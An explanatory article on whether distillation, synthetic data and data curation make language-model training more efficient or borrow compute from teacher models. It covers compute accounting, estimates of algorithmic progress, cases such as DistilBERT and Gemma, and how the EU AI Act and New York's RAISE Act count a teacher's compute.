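# Distillation, Synthetic Data and Curated Data: Efficiency Gains or Compute Borrowed from Stronger Models?

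## What are distillation, synthetic data and data curation, and why do they make training cheaper?

Distillation, synthetic data and data curation are ways to prepare a language model's training data. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. Data curation means filtering, deduplicating, weighting and ordering text that already exists. Each can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers of small models rely on them heavily.

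Google's Gemma models are a well-documented example. In mid-2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Less than a year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) described a new model with only 4 billion parameters, about a seventh as many, as "competitive with" it. The smaller model's published scores are much higher on MATH, a test of contest mathematics (75.6 against 55.6), but much lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge (43.6 against 56.9). In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a model with an effective 2.3 billion parameters (about 5 billion in all) roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers and so uses more computation on each question.

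Google trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, learned from the predictions of a teacher, another model that had already learned from text. The saving in compute may come from a better training method, or it may depend on the computation Google had already used to train the teacher.

### Counting the computation

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 of them. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty at each step, called the loss, is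 −log p(correct token). It is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The cost of all this is easy to estimate. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). Working out the adjustments (the backward pass) takes about twice as much, by the usual estimate that *ScAn-Bench* (2026) follows. That makes 6, so the training compute C of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

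C ≈ 6 × N × D

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Generating or scoring text without training requires no backward pass and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Google trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. It trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), so the same formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By this estimate, Gemma 3 4B needed roughly 1/22 as much pre-training compute, not counting the compute Google used for the teacher.

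More compute normally buys a lower loss, and it does so predictably. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a bigger model only on fewer tokens, so each budget has a best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) takes from that work a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens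 per parameter.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra for the best N at a given budget. Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves the loss depending on compute alone:

L(C) = E + K / C^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β) and K is a constant

The exponent γ is small, so lowering the loss by adding compute alone is expensive. If γ were 0.15, halving the part of the loss above E would take about a hundred times the compute. The formula is fitted to past runs, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse the further they reached beyond the compute of those runs. Developers also depart from the 20-to-1 rule on purpose. Gemma 3 4B was trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is wasteful if training is the only cost, but a small model is cheaper to run every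 time somebody uses it.

When L(C) is plotted with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, a better method shifts the curve to the left, because it reaches the same loss with less compute. The research group Epoch AI calls the factor by which the curve moves the "compute efficiency gain". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition. If the old method needs compute C to reach some performance, and the new one needs only C / f(C), then the gain is f(C). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, and the idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). If we treated the two Gemma models as equals, the gain would be about 22, and the small model's 9.6 × 10²² FLOP would count as 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute by the standard of Gemma 2.

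Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of C because it can vary with scale. A method might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for a huge one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this scale dependence among the weaknesses of effective compute as a concept. A more relevant weakness it lists is that effective compute combines catch-up progress (reaching an existing capability with less compute) and frontier progress (raising what the largest training runs can reach with a given amount of compute). Most estimates put the overall gain at several-fold a year, but catch-up progress could be fast while frontier progress is slower.

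The definition covers savings from any source. Epoch AI counts data filtering as an innovation that shifts the curve, just like a change in the network's design. Training a student model with a good teacher model also shifts it.

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged, into a single small model that needed little compute to run. They started from the observation that a good model's probabilities for the wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a model might give a photograph of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot.

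The same holds for words. Take the sentence "She poured the tea into a …" and a vocabulary of four words. In the training document the next word is "cup". An untrained student gives every word a probability of 0.25. Its teacher gives "cup" 0.60, "mug" 0.30, "glass" 0.09 and "violin" 0.01. A training step moves each logit in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

| Next word | Target from the document | Push on the logit | Target from the teacher | Push on the logit |
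|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | +0.75 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| mug | 0 | −0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| glass | 0 | −0.25 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| violin | 0 | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.24 |

Ordinary training treats "mug" as just as wrong as "violin", although "mug" would have been a good continuation. Other documents in which people pour tea into mugs will correct this, but the student has to train on enough of them. The teacher has already averaged over many such documents, and its probabilities (the soft target) give the student that average directly. Hinton and colleagues argued that soft targets hold more information per example and provide a training signal that varies less between examples, so a student can often learn from much less data.

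As a formula, the distillation loss replaces the single correct answer with a sum over every token a in the vocabulary:

Ordinary loss = −log p_S(correct token)

Distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after dividing all logits by the temperature, τ. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 2 the teacher's distribution in the example flattens to 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06, so the unlikely words count for more. Flattening also shrinks the training signal by a factor of about τ², and the τ² in front of the loss makes up for that. Developers often mix the two losses, with weight λ on the distillation loss and 1 − λ on the ordinary one. The distillation loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's distribution exactly, including its mistakes.

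Logit distillation trains the student on the teacher's full probability distribution. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its standard form, a shared vocabulary. For Gemma 3, Google used a cheaper approximation. At each position, it sampled 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest.

Distillation can also work from the teacher's generated text alone. Kim and Rush introduced this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it in two steps: the teacher writes translations, then the student trains on them as if they were ordinary data. In the tea example, the student would see "cup" in one sample and "mug" in another but never their probabilities, so each sample carries less information than a soft target.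 However, anyone who can put questions to a model can use this method. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* points out that outsiders can train on a closed model's answers even though they can't access its internals. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, this is also what most people now mean by "distillation", though the article prefers to classify it as synthetic data.

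Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. In use, though, the student continues from its own words, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that the teacher's text doesn't cover. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. The teacher needs only a forward pass over the finished answer to compute its probability for each token the student chose. In one common version, training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rated more likely than the student did, and lowers the probability of the others. If the student in the example writes "violin", the score is log(0.01 / 0.25), or −3.2, a heavy penalty. If it writes "cup", the score is log(0.60 / 0.25), or +0.9. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from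 a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

The teacher need not be a bigger model. In self-distillation, it may be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, that the student doesn't see. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats this as a separate branch. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes another use, in which developers teach a model new material and then distil from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to restore behaviour that the new training erased.

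### Synthetic data and curation

A model can produce training text by writing from scratch or by rephrasing existing text. In the first case, a developer might prompt it for a lesson on photosynthesis for twelve-year-olds followed by five exercises, and repeat this with millions of topics and readers. The facts and reasoning come from the model's own parameters, so its errors and gaps go into the data too. In the second case, the developer gives the model a web page and asks for the same content as a clear encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. The model changes the form but takes most of the facts from the page, which is presumably easier. Interconnects describes most distillation as benign work of this second kind, in which a model processes and refines existing data, using many tokens of computation to produce a few good tokens of training text.

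Microsoft AI (2026) avoided model-generated text when it pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. It used no text that it had generated with language models and tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected. Removing them all is hard because the web now contains so many.

Curation filters or reweights existing text without adding any. A typical quality filter starts with a sample of perhaps a few hundred thousand web pages, each graded on a scale of, say, 0 for spam to 5 for a good textbook page. The developer trains a small classifier to predict the grade from the page, runs it over billions of pages, and keeps those that score above a threshold. A less strict version keeps every page but shows the model the better ones more often. Gemma 3's recipe includes a reweighting step of this kind to reduce low-quality data.

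Filtering saves compute because, under the 6ND rule, a token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token of a good textbook. If half the tokens in a collection contributed nothing to the abilities a developer cared about, removing them would halve the training compute without weakening those abilities, provided enough good text remained. A filter based on human grades borrows nothing from another model, but developers can also have a strong language model grade the text, in which case the filter carries some of that model's judgement.

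### Experiment compute

Developers can usually train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed, so they settle its design in advance with many smaller runs. For example, the 400-odd models behind the scaling law were trained to work out how large a model should be for its compute budget. Experiment compute is the computation used to try out ideas, as distinct from that used for the final training run or for serving users. It is scarce, and if each trial needs a third as much compute, a laboratory can run three times as many. Epoch AI counts the strength of such compute bottlenecks among the big open questions about whether automated AI research would speed itself up.

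Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and notes that laboratories that cannot get enough chips can instead pay by the token for another company's model. This requires a better model to pay for, so a laboratory training the world's strongest model cannot take the shortcut, though it could still use a better filter to select its training data.

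## Where does the teacher's compute go when progress is measured?

A laboratory that trains on another model's outputs pays little or nothing towards the compute used to train that model. Researchers who estimate the pace of AI progress usually leave this compute out too. They compare each model's ability with the compute used in its own training run, so any gain a student model gets from its teacher looks like an improvement in training methods.

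### How researchers estimate a yearly rate

The most direct way to measure progress is to choose a fixed level of ability, such as a certain average score on a set of tests, and list every model that reaches it, with its release date and training compute. The researcher then keeps only the models that needed less compute than every earlier model on the list. When their compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, these models lie roughly along a falling line, and its slope is the rate of progress. If the line drops by a factor of ten in a year, the compute efficiency gain is 10× a year.

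Two models are enough to show the arithmetic. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the researcher Aaron Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later. Scher puts their training compute at 8.6 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the newer model scores higher. The yearly rate is then

(older compute / newer compute)^(12 / months between releases) = 11^(12 / 7.5) ≈ 46

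The newer model also writes about seven times as many tokens to get through the same tests, a cost that training compute doesn't include.

Scher repeated the exercise at a dozen levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward levels with more data was 57×. Rates at individual levels ran from 2× to about 30,000×. The highest rate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and Scher points out that nobody had found a tenfold better algorithm in that week.

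Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments under the post that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He also suspected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got the same median, 16×, and a weighted average of 44×. Shah withdrew that objection but still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and partly because reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Their forecasts for one particular level were closer than this disagreement suggests, with Scher's implying a 20-fold fall in compute over a year and Shah's about a 13-fold fall.

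Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. GPT-4 gets 1.60, for example, and GPT-5 at its high setting gets 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each family in much the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise with compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 / 0.168)), so the estimate is 6× a year. This estimate is very sensitive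 to k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4×, and using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20×.

Both results are higher than the figure people in the field quoted for years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper from Epoch AI, put the rate at about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a similar guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

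| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Most capable models at each date, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× across Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Cheapest models at each capability level | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across levels |
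| Scher, direct method | Cheapest models at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The newer estimates are higher partly because they cover more. The 2024 figure covers progress only up to 2023 and excludes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. But the ranges overlap so heavily that the table supports little more than "several-fold a year". The ranges also understate some of the problems. For instance, the 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that, without this assumption,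 the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

### What the compute figure leaves out

Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that Epoch AI counts the compute used for each model's pre-training and post-training, but not for supporting work such as generating synthetic data. A distilled model depends on compute for the student's training, the teacher's training, and the forward passes in which the teacher produces its probabilities, but the figure normally includes only the student's training. Epoch AI notes that researchers who use this figure to measure progress find a big efficiency gain.

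The teacher's compute left out of these measurements can be large even without counting the teacher's training. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate much of the training text for phi-4, a small model. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

DistilBERT is an early and simple example. Its teacher was BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a student with half as many layers and 40% fewer parameters. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. According to Epoch AI, the student needed only 3% of the compute that went into BERT.

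DistilBERT came out about a year after BERT. If 97% of BERT's performance counts as the same level of ability, the direct method gives an efficiency gain of about 33× a year. But distillation required a trained BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which eliminates the gain.

The well-known 3% figure is itself doubtful. Epoch AI doesn't show where it comes from, and Sanh and colleagues don't give it. They report that training DistilBERT took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained version of BERT, which took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of RoBERTa's, so the 3% may be a share of RoBERTa's compute. If so, DistilBERT's share of BERT's own compute was larger. The accounting problem is the same either way, since student and teacher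 together must use more compute than the teacher alone.

It would also be harsh to count all of BERT's training compute against one student, since Google had already trained BERT for its own purposes and anyone could download it. If fifty students split that compute equally, each would be assigned 2% of it, and DistilBERT's total would be 5% of BERT's training compute rather than 103%. Any total that includes the teacher's compute depends heavily on the share assigned to the student, so it means little unless that share is stated.

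Sanh and colleagues initialized DistilBERT with a copy of every second layer of BERT, then trained it partly on BERT's probabilities. When they started from random weights instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.69 points, more than the 2.96 points they lost by dropping the part of the loss that used those probabilities. DistilBERT therefore benefited from the compute Google used to train BERT through the copied weights as well as through BERT's predictions.

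### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher says explicitly that the figure of 16× to 60× a year describes catch-up progress, which is fairly easy to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure. To know how much improved methods have helped the largest models since 2012, we would need to know how good a model someone could have built with 2012 methods and a modern budget. Nobody has tried this, so researchers train small models with old methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

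If an ordinary improvement in method, such as a new design, reaches the old level of performance with a tenth of the compute, a developer can usually spend the full budget on it and reach a higher level. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given level but doesn't raise the level that the largest budget can reach.

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, and a student taught by the resulting model matches it using 10²⁴. The compute efficiency gain is 10×. By the definition of effective compute, a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should then be as good as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by the old method. But the small student did so well because a better model taught it, and no 10²⁶ model exists to teach the large student. The best available teacher is the 10²⁵ model, which the small student has already matched.

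The two rates can differ for reasons other than distillation. Scher observes that once one laboratory reaches a new level, others know it is possible and may learn how it was done. An argument in the other direction is that if extra compute improves models very little at the frontier, a better method there could match the gain from an enormous amount of extra compute, so frontier progress measured in compute would look fast.

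In practice the boundary is blurred, because the leading developers have their own teacher models. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, and sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. A developer could train a model too expensive to offer widely, distil it, and release the student as its best product. Outsiders would see a new frontier model with a modest training run, although the same company had also trained the larger model.

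### What happens without distilled models

If borrowed compute were inflating these estimates, leaving out distilled models should lower them. Ho and colleagues got 6× a year in their main analysis, which left out distilled models, and about 5× when they included them, a small change in the opposite direction. The change is probably not meaningful, because they also added a fourth family of models, Qwen 2.5, to their estimate of k. When k comes from one Llama family at a time, including distilled models makes little difference: the estimate stays at 5× for the original Llama and 20× for Llama 3.1, and falls from 4× to 3× for Llama 2.

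This comparison could hardly have found a large effect, though, because it follows the most capable models at each date, and distilled models are mostly small, cheap ones that seldom appear in that group. Ho and colleagues also ran a more informative version of the analysis, which followed the models with the highest b, meaning the most ability for their compute. A good student ought to stand out in that group, but distilled models still made little difference. The rate rose from 8× to 9× with the original Llama's k and stayed the same with the other two.

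That is some evidence that openly distilled models don't drive the estimates, but it is weak because developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues also think many recent models trained on synthetic data, in amounts that outsiders can't determine. A group of supposedly undistilled models may therefore have benefited from a good deal of teacher compute. Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case that better data explains fast progress. It remains unsure whether they can account for it, because studies that try to exclude both still find very high rates of progress.

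Scher thinks the exclusion is wrong in principle, and that a measure of catch-up progress should include help from existing models because they will normally be available to help train later ones. This seems right if we want to know what a follower has to spend to match an existing model whose owner allows access. But that measure would mislead anyone who wanted to know how quickly the leading model could improve on a fixed budget.

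### Three questions for any gain

A single yearly rate can't tell us whether a particular technique saves compute or only moves the cost to somebody else. It helps to ask three things about each one:

- Does the gain survive at full cost, with the teacher's inference and a stated share of its training included?
- Does it raise the frontier, so that the largest training run reaches further than before?
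- Could a developer have had it with no stronger model to learn from?

DistilBERT fails all three tests if we count all of BERT's training compute toward it. If that compute is shared among enough other students, DistilBERT passes the first test but still fails the other two. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size against training tokens passes all three, because it involves no teacher and a developer can apply it to the largest training run in the world without already having a better model.

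### How regulators count the compute

Lawmakers face the same bookkeeping problem, because several laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet security requirements. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and a recital specifies that this includes compute used to generate synthetic data. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not include that compute, according to Epoch AI.

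The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers must generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If they generate private synthetic data, they must count the forward passes, including those for text they discard, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and they give 2 August 2026 as the date from which it can impose fines.

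The same list exempts the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". It also exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. The Commission counts the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. It doesn't explicitly mention the teacher's forward passes in logit distillation, although the general rule seems to cover them.

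Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ to generate private text with it, and trains a student on that text with 5 × 10²⁴. The student's compute counts as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold even if the student performs nearly as well as its teacher. The student is therefore not automatically presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

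If a developer starts a model from another model's weights, the European Commission wants the compute used to train those weights counted too. The developer of a modern, much larger DistilBERT, with half its layers copied from the teacher, would apparently have to count the teacher's training compute, but would not have to for a student of the same size that learned from the same teacher after starting from random weights.

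*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to design training that satisfies its wording but avoids its purpose. It also recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, on the grounds that the present one covers too many models. That would leave still more room for capable student models below the threshold.

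Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count the teacher's cost and compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported as costing less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of its stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from somebody else, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and everyone can use them. A company would therefore count a teacher it trained itself but not an open one it downloaded, as Hugging Face did with BERT. To stop developers from avoiding the count by releasing their own teachers, they suggest counting anything a developer itself released in, say, the previous six months.

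The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature, so the June wording may not match the final law. A rule based on a model's origins avoids having to divide up the teacher's compute, but regulators have to find out which model was the teacher.

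## How much of measured progress comes from data rather than algorithms?

Estimates of yearly AI progress count every improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. Researchers usually call this remainder "algorithmic progress", although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Unlike a new network design, better data may depend heavily on a stronger model, if that model wrote or selected it. But it may also involve no stronger model, if the developer just found more good books.

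### The case for data

According to Epoch AI, the best argument for attributing progress to data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks people want models to do. A developer using Llama 2's kind of data would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3.

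Epoch AI makes a similar point over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3's design does differ in places. For example, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But it is hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

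Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI laboratories, has had over $1 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI puts the data costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. Some of that money pays for expert-written answers and some for practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. The spending suggests that the laboratories find such data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

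Some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from training on the subjects that benchmarks test. Newer training sets contain huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering, much of it synthetic and much of it similar to benchmark questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 is probably still better at predicting an obscure forum post from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. The gain is useful as long as the tests resemble the work people want done.

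None of this evidence is enough to calculate the share of measured progress that comes from data. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 also doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of more text.

### The case for a few big changes in method

Gundlach and colleagues took an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce the gain from known algorithmic inventions. They mainly used ablation experiments, in which a researcher changes one component of a model, retrains it, and measures the change in compute needed to reach the same loss. They tested several components that developers had improved since 2017, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

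The gains also overlapped. The individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9× more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network the Transformer replaced. Even after including other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers and better datasets, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76× gain at this small scale.

They found a possible explanation for the rest when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is training compute. This small difference in exponents implies that each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9× to 29×. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023,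 the advantage of early Transformers over LSTMs reaches 352×.

The other big change was Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. An earlier rule put most of any extra compute into bigger models and too little into more text. This mistake wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it improved compute efficiency by about 3.7× by 2023.

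Together, the two changes account for about 1,300× of the total 3,360× gain, and everything else contributed the remaining factor of 2.6×. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add, and the two changes make up 88% of the gain.

If this is right, measured progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The usual method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between 2018 and 2025, even though the algorithms had not changed.

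The total depends on a very long extrapolation, though. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The 3,360× figure is for models trained with about 10²² FLOP, and an earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10²³. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In either case, the same two changes would still account for most of the total.

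The study also provides little evidence about data, because every model trained on the same collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues found an estimate of up to 3× for better datasets in the literature, but considered it too uncertain to include in their 3,360× total. That total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Better data could explain the gap, but so could a small error in the exponents or many small, uncounted inventions. Fogelson, a coauthor, has said that they don't claim data must account for the difference.

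### Two ways of measuring performance

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different measures of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, while the argument for data concerns test scores. Training a model mostly on textbooks may greatly improve its exam scores without making it any better at predicting ordinary web pages. Byrnes notes that the earlier 22,000× estimate also relied on predicting text, so better training data would have affected it only slightly.

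Ranking models by loss can give a different order from ranking them by benchmark scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, compares the two rankings for a set of trial models. The agreement score was 42% when Yandex measured loss on text held back from the training data, and 93% when it measured loss on benchmark data.

So algorithms could account for most of the progress in predicting text, and data for most of the progress on benchmarks. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, and they are the basis for the newer estimates of yearly progress, which run to 10× or more. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute. Methods that pay off only at larger scale can't easily explain that, but better data can.

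### Splitting the cost of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a convenient case study because people keep retraining it for less money. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. By early 2026, nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less.

Byrnes suggested a way to divide up that factor, but it is a guess made as a quick check, and he says he has no experience training language models. Gundlach has since made a separate estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), for an earlier replication that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024.

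| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | about 10× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | not estimated separately |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× | about 2.25× |
| Data | 8× | about 3×, including fewer repeats |
| Total | 600× | about 70× |

In Byrnes's version, data is the largest factor. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Since the comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge, the educational pages very likely helped a lot.

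Gundlach thinks much of this gain came from how developers used the data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. It would have saved much compute by collecting more pages of the same quality and training on them once. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, at a fixed amount of data, gives a 2× to 4× benefit. This estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI never published the number of repeats, and other estimates of that number range from 12 to 100.

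A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides better evidence about the learning algorithm. Competitors train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, and the organizers record every winning entry. The data is also fixed, so improvements can't come from changing it. Gundlach estimates that training at this scale has become about 1.6 times more efficient each year, and that nearly all the improvement since 2024 came from using fewer operations rather than getting more operations per second out of the chips. Adding a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it raises the long-run rate to about 2.2× a year. Some of the winning techniques probably don't work for larger models.

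One commenter on Byrnes's post offered a counterexample to the idea that data explains most of the gains. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher reached the same score as two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of their compute. None of the developers had used distillation or text aimed at the benchmark, so the commenter credited DeepMind's methods, though no single method in the published paper obviously explained the gap.

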